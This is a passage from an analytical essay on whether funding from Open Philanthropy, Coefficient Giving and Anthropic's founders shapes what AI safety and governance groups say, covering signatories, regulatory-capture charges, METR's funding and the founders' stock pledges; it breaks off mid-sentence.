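In the table, "yes" under funding means the group has received large grants and has no known break with the funder. "Silent" means nobody from the group was on the MisAnthropic list at launch. A dash means the group's position on the three earlier proposals is unclear, not that the group was silent.

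| Group | Funded by Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving? | Earlier proposals | MisAnthropic Statement at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Yes | — | Silent |
| CSET | Yes | — | Silent |
| RAND | Yes, for particular projects | — | Silent |
| Horizon Institute | Yes | — | Silent |
| IAPS | Yes | — | Silent |
| FAR AI | Yes | — | Silent |
| Redwood Research | Yes | — | Silent |
| Center for AI Safety | Earlier | Its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047 | Signed as an institution; director also signed |
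| MIRI | Earlier | Its founder refused to sign the 2023 letter because it asked for too little | President signed |
| Future of Life Institute | Earlier | Published the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement | Three leaders signed |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Earlier | Its founder signed the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement | Executive director signed |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Earlier | — | Silent |
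| METR | Tries to avoid its money | — | Silent |
| PauseAI US | None known | Founded after the 2023 letter | Founder signed |

That makes one institutional signature and seven personal ones, all from groups outside the top seven rows. The choice of groups exaggerates this contrast. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, is in the table partly because its director signed. Adding ControlAI would make the contrast stronger, since its founder and its US director both signed, and *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile opinion piece in Dossier, describes its proposals for a British law against superintelligent AI. Adding small unfunded groups that nobody asked to sign would weaken the contrast.

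According to Oliver Habryka, ARC and METR had both been trying to avoid Open Philanthropy's money, so fear of losing it is a poor explanation for their silence. METR has another reason to be careful, because it needs AI companies' cooperation to test their models well. Redwood may have a similar reason. RAND gets much of its revenue from the US government and might avoid a petition against a company no matter who funded its AI work.

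People may also decline to sign a letter because they want stronger measures than it proposes, so a missing signature isn't reliable evidence of a softer position. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, didn't sign the 2023 letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too little.

### Why such a table can't settle the question

Suppose someone surveyed 20 groups, ten funded by one donor and ten not, and found that one of the funded groups and six of the unfunded groups backed a pause. At least two different histories could have produced this large gap.

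Under the first explanation, the nine funded groups that don't back a pause never did, and the donor chose them for that reason. On this account, the money hasn't changed anyone's position.

In the second case, the donor *influenced* the groups it funded. Five of the ten backed a pause before they got any money, nearly the same share as among the unfunded groups. Four of those five dropped the demand after their grants arrived.

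The final survey is identical in both cases. Only the earlier positions differ, so an investigator has to find out what each group said before its first grant. She also has to look at the unfunded groups over the same years, in case everyone was changing their mind. The calculation is

$$E = (F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}})$$

where $F$ is the number of funded groups that back a pause, $U$ is the number of unfunded groups that do, and $E$ is the change that goes with the funding.

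| History | Funded groups for a pause, before and after | Unfunded groups for a pause, before and after | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 1, then 1 | 6, then 6 | 0 |
| Influence | 5, then 1 | 6, then 6 | −4 |
| The idea goes out of fashion everywhere | 3, then 1 | 8, then 6 | 0 |

In the third history, two funded groups dropped the demand after getting their grants, but two unfunded groups dropped it as well, so the money probably wasn't the reason. Without the unfunded groups for comparison, a critic could accurately cite the two funded ones as evidence that grants soften positions.

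This test can still miss influence. If the four groups dropped the demand a few months before their grants because they hoped to be funded, an investigator who compared their positions the day before the grant and the day after would see no change. She would have to start her record before the groups had any reason to seek the donor's support.

The test is also hard to apply to AI governance, because few people were demanding a pause before 2023. GovAI got its first grant from Open Philanthropy in 2020, so it probably had no position on a pause to abandon. A group founded with the funder's money has no earlier positions at all. For many of the groups campaigners complain about, then, there is no before-and-after comparison to make.

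### Groups whose funding changed

A few groups have a longer record, and the Center for AI Safety's is the most interesting.

Good Ventures gave the Center about $5 million before May 2023, when the Center published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. So the grant didn't stop the Center from talking bluntly about extinction, at a time when many people in the field thought such talk would make them look foolish.

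The extinction statement didn't threaten Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, so SB 1047 is a better test. In 2024 the Center's political arm co-sponsored the bill, and Anthropic asked legislators to weaken the original version. By then the Center had received at least $9 million from Good Ventures. In November 2026 the Center went much further and attacked Anthropic by name.

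A believer in capture could point out that the Center became more hostile to Anthropic as its funding fell. Its grantmakers' tax filings list nothing from Good Ventures for 2024. If the Center no longer expected money from the funder, it had little to lose by 2026, and its boldness would fit a group that had stopped censoring itself. But in those years Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause and told investors about AI that helps to build AI. Those changes alone could have made a critic angrier, regardless of grants. The Center is also too young to have much of a record from before its first large grant, so there is little to compare its later positions with.

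Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI grew from $500,000 in 2016 to $7.7 million over two years in 2020. MIRI mostly did technical research in that period. In 2023, after the last of these grants should have run out, it shifted to seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence. Habryka wrote in 2024 that MIRI could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy.

The order of events fits the idea that losing a funder frees a group to speak, but it fits MIRI's own explanation at least as well. MIRI said that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that the public had become more willing to listen. Yudkowsky had also published his despair about that research in spring 2022, around when the 2020 grant would have been ending, so he doesn't seem to have been softening his views for the funder. The dates rule out the treaty campaign as the reason MIRI's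 earlier grants ended, though it may well be why no new ones followed.

The Future of Life Institute got a grant of about $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2015 and published the pause letter eight years later. This is weak evidence either way about whether funding softens a group's positions, because in the meantime the Institute had received a very large gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, and no longer needed other funders' approval.

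The Center for Human-Compatible AI is a better counterexample to capture than any of these. Open Philanthropy helped launch it in 2016 and gave it a further $11.4 million over five years from 2021. Its founder, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had been warning about advanced AI before the first grant and continued to do so publicly afterward. In March 2023, about halfway through the second grant's term, he was one of the most prominent signatories of the pause letter.

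Russell's case shows that funding from Open Philanthropy doesn't silence everybody, but he is a famous professor with a permanent job, and he signed as an individual. A 27-year-old at a think tank that will close if its grant isn't renewed has much more to lose. Campaigners care about whether the funding silences people in that position, and the evidence on that is mostly testimony.

### What Habryka says about reputation

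Habryka has a stake in the argument because his organisation lost its funding. He also knows many of the people involved. He called his account speculation about behaviour that people have reasons to disguise, and said he was confident of the broad trends but less sure of the details.

In his account, Open Philanthropy funds work on the long-term future only by people it thinks will never embarrass it. They shouldn't say strange or controversial things, associate with anything Dustin Moskovitz dislikes, or annoy the funder's potential allies. He says the funder never states these conditions because stating them would itself look bad, but a group that doesn't follow them gets less money each time, or none.

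Habryka complained of a "terrible fog" around what the funder would and wouldn't support. If this is right, the uncertainty would encourage self-censorship. A director who has to guess the funder's limits will probably be more cautious than one who knows them, and may give up things the funder would have accepted.

Some of Habryka's evidence is shaky. He listed more than a dozen thinkers who had shaped the field and who, he believed, could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, but Open Philanthropy was employing one of them, Joe Carlsmith, at the time. Habryka explained that he meant money for the work these people thought most important, which is a much weaker claim and harder to check. He later added Carl Shulman as a probable counterexample. He also acknowledged that the funder had supported almost everyone on the list, directly or indirectly, in 2022, though he didn't think this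 was evidence of anything. Another commenter thought the timing suggested that the funder had become more cautious after Holden Karnofsky stepped away.

Habryka is much milder about Anthropic. He thought criticising the company was "slightly risky" for a grantee, but mostly not something the funder would panic about. He said Open Philanthropy had been far worse about this in the past and had become more reasonable. He thought criticising OpenAI no longer carried much risk, because the funder's relationship with that company had broken down after the attempt to remove Sam Altman. In his view, concern about reputation did the most damage on other subjects.

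Even Habryka, a very harsh critic of the funder, doesn't think protecting Anthropic explains most of the funder's behaviour, which is awkward for Holly Elmore's account. But another of his claims supports her a little. In his view, grantees could safely mix praise of Anthropic with criticism as long as they took no controversial overall position, but telling the company that it was harmful or should stop could be risky for them. Both a demand for a pause and the MisAnthropic Statement would carry that risk.

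He also distinguished the staff from the donors. He agreed that Open Philanthropy was willing to work with people who strongly criticised it, but he thought this was much less true of Good Ventures, and that public criticism of Moskovitz could affect whether a grant was approved. So a grantee might have reason to watch what she says even if her grantmaker tolerates criticism.

### The blocked briefings

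A second commenter, replying to Habryka, claimed to have seen Open Philanthropy try to "block or restrain" several efforts to explain the dangers of AI plainly to policymakers. This may be the most serious accusation of influence in the dispute. The commenter made it even though they are more relaxed than Habryka about political caution and think some networking and tact are good for the field.

Trying to stop someone else's briefing goes further than choosing which briefings to fund, because it affects what people say even if they never wanted a grant. The commenter expected the funder to answer that the people involved were too inexperienced and could do lasting harm. The commenter agreed that this was a real dilemma, because people who understood the danger often knew little about policy, and people who knew policy had often only just started thinking about advanced AI. But the commenter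 thought the funder had repeatedly got the balance wrong.

The commenter named no briefing, grantmaker or official, so nobody can check the accusation. "Block" could mean a threat or a worried phone call. The commenter also said the problem had become less severe, perhaps because Open Philanthropy had changed its mind about advocacy or because advocates had found other money. The accusation does fit with what happened to the Center for AI Policy, where donors relied on private opinions about who was fit to talk to Congress. But one anonymous recollection is not strong evidence, as it would be if several people who had tried to brief officials independently described the same experience.

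The same commenter said that Open Philanthropy's leaders had steered a lot of talented people towards evaluations and responsible scaling policies, and attributed this to a bias towards trusting the AI companies. The steering itself is plausible, since Luke Muehlhauser and Karnofsky both favoured such policies and funders tend to pay for work they believe in.

The commenter predicted that most people would eventually see this as a mistake. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its promise to pause makes the prediction look better, at least for the scaling policies. But being wrong isn't evidence of a bad motive. The commenter also offered an innocent explanation, that staff at the funder may be less sure than their critics that disaster is coming, and more hopeful that a company like Anthropic will work out how to make AI safe.

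The commenter also described a shared outlook, saying that people around Open Philanthropy feel pressure to "check in" with others before they say or do anything, and are criticized far more for acting than for doing nothing. The commenter suspected that the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement would never have appeared if Hendrycks had been deeply part of that circle, because people would have made him defend the plan in a document of ten pages or more.

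Hendrycks's organisation did have the money, so if this guess is right, the grant did not hold him back, but belonging to the social circle would have. A group could then take Good Ventures' money and stay independent as long as its leader's friends were elsewhere, while a group that refused the money but belonged to the circle might not be independent. ARC and METR's silence in November 2026 would fit this guess, but their wish to stay neutral would also explain it.

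### FAR AI and the Center's newsletter

Habryka also had the sense that FAR AI, a grantee, had been quite unhappy with Open Philanthropy for repeatedly pushing it away from intellectual work it thought important and towards training and recruiting new people.

This account is second-hand, and FAR AI may remember it differently. If it happened, the funder influenced the kind of work FAR AI did rather than its opinions. Donors do this routinely, and most don't regard it as improper. It resembles the clearest finding of the study of corporate gifts, that money affects the subjects a non-profit takes up. Such influence can still alter a debate, because a lab that spends its year running workshops publishes fewer papers that might embarrass somebody. Habryka also doubted at the time that FAR AI could get more money for some of its projects. The two evidently reached an arrangement, since FAR AI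 received the largest grant in its history from this funder in September 2025.

After the MisAnthropic Statement, the Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that safety organisations had criticised Anthropic relatively little, and that fear of losing future funding or jobs discouraged them from doing so. It also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had built most of the AI safety field and were "roughly its sole funder".

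The last part is wrong on any ordinary reading. Most of the field's money in 2025 came through Coefficient Giving, and its main donors, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have never led Anthropic. Perhaps the Center was treating the funder and the company as one group, but it would need to argue for that. The Center is better placed than most outsiders to know whether the fear is real, since it works with many of these groups and has relied on the funder's grants. But it had just asked people to sign a statement and had an obvious interest in explaining why some of them hadn't. It also gave a second possible reason for the lack of criticism, that people in the field assume Anthropic is the most responsible company, and those who sincerely assume this would not be holding back out of fear.

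### Muehlhauser's list of critics

In late 2024, Muehlhauser responded to the doubts about criticism by posting a colleague's list of public criticisms of frontier AI companies by Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees. He called it a "convenience sample", meaning whatever examples were easy to find.

Habryka checked the list and doubted that Open Philanthropy had ever funded two of the people on it, both journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. Muehlhauser's colleague looked again and agreed that both had been included by mistake. Muehlhauser offered a critical tweet by a grantee, Matt Reardon, as a similar example.

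Habryka also asked about Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC. Muehlhauser replied that Open Philanthropy had funded ARC before and would do so again if ARC needed the money. Neyman can therefore fairly be listed among people with some connection to the funder. He is less useful as an example of someone risking a grant, because ARC had been avoiding Open Philanthropy's money for a time.

Despite its errors, the list still disproves the claim that grantees never criticise AI companies, since one clear case would be enough for that. But it can't show how often people hold back. If 300 people in a field were on the funder's grants and 30 of them had attacked an AI company in public, the colleague could find all 30 and make an impressive list. That list would be the same whether ten or 150 of the other 270 had wanted to say something similar but kept quiet, because it includes only people who spoke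 publicly.

Muehlhauser thinks his grantees criticise the companies too rarely, so he presumably didn't intend the list to show that they do it enough. Sorting the list by company would make it more informative. On Habryka's account, a grantee in late 2024 could attack OpenAI freely, and only blunt criticism of Anthropic carried a risk. Thirty attacks on OpenAI would therefore not be evidence against his account, but he would find it hard to explain even five outright calls from grantees for Anthropic to stop.

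## Why do opponents of AI regulation draw the opposite conclusion from the same ties?

Pause campaigners say Open Philanthropy's money has made AI governance groups too timid, while opponents of AI regulation conclude from the same grants, shares and marriage that it has made them too alarmist. These opponents think frightened politicians will pass rules that Anthropic can afford to follow and its competitors can't.

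Opponents of AI regulation call this regulatory capture, which happens when officials who are supposed to control an industry end up serving some of the companies in it. Pause campaigners consider a think tank captured if it has stopped criticising Anthropic, but opponents of regulation consider it captured if it helps to bring in rules that suit the company, even if it criticises Anthropic freely.

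### Horizon's fellows in Congress

Politico made an early form of the charge in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute, which it had "effectively created" in 2022. The three senators leading the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another senator, Richard Blumenthal, was planning a licensing system for AI companies, and the Horizon fellow in his office had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether the fellow was helping with the plan.

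A 1970 law lets non-profits pay people to work in government offices, and other organisations run similar fellowships. But Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, said fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit its backers. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest, given Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of Congress's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows.

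Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He also said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but he didn't answer when Politico asked what share of its money still came from the funder. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the funder had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. He called it "misguided" to think that financial interests motivated the funder or its grantees.

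Politico also found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that complicates these answers. In it, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Such an invitation will attract like-minded applicants, so the pool could have leaned towards the funder's views even if nobody screened for them.

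### Would licences have helped Anthropic?

The main critics in Politico's reporting weren't opposed to regulation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, wanted Congress to address harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation, and worried that talk of extinction would distract it. She also thought that requiring a licence to build advanced AI would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could meet the conditions. People who want hardly any AI rules have since made much the same argument about competition.

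Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and favor start-ups, which could ignore the rules because they were building less dangerous systems.

Raji and Levine could both be right, but about different competitors. Suppose a town requires every bakery with more than five ovens to buy a $10,000 safety licence. A baker with two ovens gains a little, because his big rival has a new expense. But a baker with five ovens who wants a sixth must first pay $10,000 for a licence, and the big bakery gains if he decides not to expand.

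Anthropic's public position in 2023 doesn't fit the charge well. That June, co-founder Jack Clark said he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Meanwhile, several people at institutions funded by Open Philanthropy were promoting it, including Paul Scharre of CNAS and Jason Matheny of RAND, who recommended it to Congress. Matheny had just become a trustee of Anthropic's trust, so Raji could fairly cite him as someone close to the company who wanted licensing. Still, Clark's public opposition to what people at funded institutions were requesting is awkward for both pause campaigners and opponents of regulation.

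The dates are also weak evidence about influence at RAND. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for AI research in April 2023. On 19 April Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to a network of policy groups and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He would hardly have had time to write and share the proposal after the grant arrived, so he probably held this view beforehand, unless he had known for months that the money was coming. RAND said the funding had no bearing on its recommendations.

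Politico reported that Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, was then one of Anthropic's four directors. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. But directors are supposed to look after the company they serve, and pause campaigners wanted Anthropic to stop its main work, so this tie matters more to their case than to Raji's. Muehlhauser had formal responsibilities to Anthropic in the year Open Philanthropy turned Elmore down. That is a plainer conflict of interest than a friendship or a job offer two years later, though it doesn't show that he decided her case or that the directorship affected his judgement.

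### How the charge spread

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear. In a follow-up post he said the company had consistently positioned itself as "a foe of the Trump administration", according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. These complaints are in tension, since a company hoping to profit from federal rules would normally befriend the people writing them. Anthropic could still have hoped for helpful laws from the states, and it endorsed California's SB 53.

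That same week OpenAI explained why it had sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to safety non-profits such as Encode. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, and the company found it suspicious that several groups also opposed its restructuring. But groups that share a worry often object to the same thing without coordinating.

A partisan newsletter, The Dossier, brought the charge to a much larger audience in spring 2026. It accused effective altruists of building Humans First, a group aimed at conservatives, as a fake grassroots organisation. Staff at the Center for AI Safety had founded the group, and The Dossier said the Center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Sacks shared the article in a post that got more than 21 million views, by The Dossier's count, and Musk amplified it. But the Center organised the statement calling Anthropic unsafe that November,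 so it is a poor example of a group that became the company's ally because of its funding.

In September the Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which said explicitly that the company's allies back organisations that warn about AI. The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION* alleged a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a government slowdown. Part of its case concerns the July 2026 open letter from employees of AI companies, which Encode and another non-profit, Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise. The Review traced Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through, among other things, a 2016 conference talk and a donation to a political committee that gets most of its money, indirectly, from Anthropic. Ties like these can't show that anyone planned the letter on a funder's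 behalf, though messages or minutes could. The Review also accuses this circle of organising something close to what Elmore says its members refuse to support.

In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to people who call the warnings marketing or regulatory capture. He says AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage employees from talking about extinction, and that a company wanting to spread this fear wouldn't silence the staff who feel it most. This counts against the idea that Anthropic wants as much alarm as possible, but the company might still want a limited amount, expressed by its chief executive rather than by employees who have just resigned.

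Many of the people spreading the charge have interests of their own. Musk's AI company competes with Anthropic, and Marc Andreessen, another critic of AI regulation whom The Dossier counts as sympathetic, invests in AI start-ups. Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the top backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Its sister organisation, Build American AI, paid a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics of the industry, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. Leading the Future said a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that another group, which has Sacks's blessing, planned to spend more than $100 million on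 Republicans in the 2026 midterm elections.

The grants on the other side are still real. But if a financial interest is enough to discredit an argument about AI policy, it discredits most of the arguments on both sides.

### Kevin Bass's chain

Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, made a more elaborate accusation on X on 14 September 2026, just after Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Bass (2026) claimed that one such evaluator, METR, depends on the growth of Anthropic's stock and so can't judge the company independently. He also claimed that the same money pays for journalism that frightens the public, which increases the demand for evaluators and regulation. His post had drawn nearly 5 million views by the time Protos covered it.

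| Bass's claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures | Mostly documented; he says they are in "our foundation", but no filing confirms it yet |
| They are worth more than $7.7 billion and make up most of its portfolio | Overstated |
| Good Ventures is the main funder of the groups around Anthropic | Documented for AI safety in general, though not for every group |
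| Its money supports METR | Inferred |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | METR denies taking money from AI companies |
| Its money supports the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Documented through Coefficient Giving |
| Tarbell promotes alarm because of who funds it | Inferred; Tarbell says donors don't control its reporting |
| Alarm makes Anthropic more valuable | Inferred |

Alexander Berger's correction, that the shares didn't literally go to Coefficient Giving, leaves the first link standing, because Bass's post names Good Ventures.

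On Forbes's figures, $7.7 billion is the most the stake could have been worth in May. Bass wrote that it was worth "more than" this, so he turned a maximum into a minimum. His claim about the portfolio also looks too strong. Good Ventures' latest available filing lists $10.1 billion in assets. If that included about $500 million of Anthropic shares, everything else came to $9.6 billion, and the shares at their new price would have been less than half of the total:

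$$\frac{7.7}{9.6 + 7.7} \approx 45\%$$

At the price of Anthropic's November offering, the same maximum stake would be worth $12 billion, or 56 percent. Bass's claim may have come true after he made it, if the couple own that much and the foundation's other assets haven't changed greatly. He also argued that the organisations around Anthropic would be crippled or die if it failed, but a foundation with $9.6 billion in other assets could keep funding them for years.

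### Who pays METR?

METR states that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies". Its *Why donate?* says it also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. While raising funds, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it hadn't accepted payment from frontier labs for running evaluations.

METR does take other help from AI companies, including what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. In October 2026 Anthropic also gave six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices, and kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR therefore depends on Anthropic for access, regardless of who pays its salaries.

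Bass's remark about the payroll applies more to the consulting firm Accenture. Days after his post, Anthropic said it would pay Accenture to embed evaluators and admitted that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

METR's published list of donors includes the Audacious Project, which provided METR's first large funding, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. None of these would close if Anthropic did. Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving aren't on the list, which fits Oliver Habryka's remark that METR had tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's money. But the list has no amounts, and its main entries end with "many others". It also includes pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, which combine gifts from several donors, so some of Moskovitz's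 money could have reached METR that way.

Some of Anthropic's investors have a more direct link to METR than the one in Bass's post. METR also thanks Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose respective backers, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. If they still own their shares, some of METR's donors gain when Anthropic does, without Moskovitz being involved. How much this matters depends on how much they gave. METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, and a breakdown of that sum by donor would be more informative than the links Bass traces.

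### Tarbell and the "doom machine"

The grants to Tarbell are much easier to trace. Coefficient Giving's archive lists two awards totaling $3.7 million, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving had supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell is therefore one of the groups that most clearly depend on the funder.

Bass lists The Verge, *Science* and *TIME* among the publications that carry Tarbell's articles. Those publications have their own editors, who would have to accept an article before it ran. But grants that pay reporters to cover the dangers of AI will probably produce more articles about them, even if every article is accurate and no donor reads a draft. This is another case of uneven growth, and it can happen without Tarbell lying or Coefficient Giving considering Anthropic's share price.

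The last step in the chain, from public fear to Anthropic's profits, is the weakest. Fear might lead to rules that hurt the company's rivals, but it might also lead to a pause in AI development. Bass treats Jacob Coxon as a product of the cycle, even though Coxon resigned before he owned any Anthropic shares, and he suggested a temporary ban on more capable models.

### Can both charges be right?

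Pause campaigners and opponents of regulation agree that many of these groups depend heavily on one funder, and the evidence partly supports them. Politico reported, for example, that nearly all of CSET's funding came from Open Philanthropy, which gave it another $42 million in 2021. CSET confirmed that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor but said it had complete discretion over its own research.

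Elmore and Bass disagree about how a group under Anthropic's influence would behave. Elmore expects it to avoid calling for a pause, and Bass expects it to spread alarm. If silence and warnings both count as signs of loyalty to Anthropic, nothing a group says could clear it of the charge.

Opposing charges against a funder do not cancel out or show that it has got the balance right. It may still have used improper influence, even if the result falls between what the two sides want.

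On this account, the financial interest would favor moderate regulation. Suppose again that an Anthropic share would be worth $100 with no new rules and $40 under a pause. If moderate rules hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, the share might be worth $110 under those rules. A funder who cared only about the price would then pay for groups that want testing and reporting, and turn away both pause campaigners and people who want no rules. If moderate rules only add to Anthropic's expenses, the share might be worth $95, and the same funder should pay people to fight all regulation. Open Philanthropy's grants look nothing like that, so a financial explanation of them requires that moderate rules make the share worth more than it would be with no new rules.

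Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists could test Sacks's view of the company's interests by comparing how its share price and those of Alphabet and Meta move when a legislature unexpectedly passes or drops an AI bill. If Anthropic regularly gained on its rivals when moderate rules advanced, that would support his view, but it would show only that the funder had a motive.

Evidence that the motive affected grants or policy positions would have to come from cases where Anthropic wanted something other than moderate regulation. In one such case, Clark opposed the licences proposed in 2023, while people at RAND and CNAS supported them. In another, Anthropic asked legislators to weaken California's SB 1047, which the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored. Both cases count against the idea that Anthropic's interests decide what funded groups say, but not against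 the milder idea that the funder prefers moderate rules for its own reasons and that its money favours them over both a pause and no regulation.

Researchers would still need to compare what groups said before and after their first grants to tell whether the money changed the groups' views or went to groups that already held them. If the money moved groups towards the middle, it should have moved them from both sides, and some that had dismissed catastrophic risk should have started to take it seriously. RAND would be a good test case because it is decades older than Open Philanthropy, and its researchers who don't work on the funder's grants could serve as the comparison group.

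## What changes when the money comes from Anthropic's own founders and staff?

Dustin Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, so a governance group that relies on him depends only partly on how well Anthropic does financially. Anthropic's founders and staff are about to become major donors too, and most of what the founders have promised is Anthropic stock. A group that relied on their gifts could lose income whenever Anthropic lost value, and its donors would own, run or work for the company it was supposed to watch.

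### How much have they promised?

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer used a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8 percent of the company:

$$0.018 \times \$380\text{ billion} \times 0.8 \approx \$5.4\text{ billion}$$

That made about $38 billion for all seven.

Anthropic has since gone public, selling shares at $83 each in November 2026. The price fell to $73.85 on 25 November, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, but closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. The offering had closed by 4 December, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) put the total raised, including the private placement, at $119.5 billion.

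Multiplying 1.8 percent by the new market value would give an unreliable answer. The founders' percentages have probably fallen as Anthropic issued new shares, and news reports disagree about the market value. On 3 December CNA put it at $1.63 trillion and ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) at nearly $2.2 trillion, apparently because they counted different shares. It's safer to start from the number of shares the founders own. After the offering they had about 1.673 billion between them, going by the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*:

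$$1.673\text{ billion} \times \$121.04 \times 0.8 \approx \$162\text{ billion}$$

| | Basis | Each founder's pledge | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Company valued at $380 billion | $5.4 billion | $38 billion |
| Offering, November 2026 | $83 a share | $16 billion | $111 billion |
| Low point, 25 November | $73.85 a share | $14 billion | $99 billion |
| Close on 3 December | $121.04 a share | $23 billion | $162 billion |

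The pledge gained $63 billion in eight days. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to the Associated Press.

Anthropic's other employees, about 5,300 people, also have shares to give. About half take part in a programme in which the company matches their stock donations, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported that the founders' pledge, the matching programme and a new company fund together cover roughly 20 percent of Anthropic's shares.

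The company fund creates the most direct dependence. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board can add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline. Suppose Anthropic is worth $100 at the baseline, so the fund has $5. If the company grows to $150 and the board adds the 2 percent, the fund has 7 percent of $150, or $10.50. The fund more than doubles when the company grows by half, so a charity that expects grants from it has a strong reason to hope that Anthropic keeps growing.

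### Where will the money go?

Much of the money will probably go to causes other than AI. Charities that work on poverty, global health and animal welfare are preparing for donations, and Anthropic has suggested that its fund might help workers who lose out because of AI. But AI safety is a small field, and even a small share could transform it. The 2026 forecasts for the field's main funders add up to about $1.8 billion. If the founders gave another $1.2 billion a year, they would supply 40 percent of the new total and use less than 1 percent of their pledge at the December price.

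Donors this rich usually want advice. Transformer expects Coefficient Giving to attract some of them, because it now runs funds that outsiders can join and invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar services. Smith called Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and reported that people expect it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new AI fortunes.

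Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, was more cautious, telling Smith that nobody could predict how much money would come because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will decide for themselves. In July he had said that he didn't expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", the Associated Press reported.

Berger also told Smith that philanthropists should pay for AI safeguards because governments move too slowly and, as for the companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." Philanthropists can train experts whom regulators might later hire. This is a good argument for Moskovitz's money but a weaker one for money from Anthropic's founders. If they paid most of the salaries at the groups that check Anthropic's work, the result would be closer to the self-regulation Berger warns about, even if the founders gave as private citizens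 and never asked for anything.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the development of the responsible scaling policy it released in February 2026, has acknowledged the problem. The policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires those reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to Transformer, Karnofsky noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A non-profit can receive those donations without owning Anthropic shares, so it might meet the requirement and still depend on Anthropic's staff for money.

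### Can a group be captured before it has anything to hide?

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum answered yes in an essay written soon after Transformer's article. The essay describes a loop that nobody designed:

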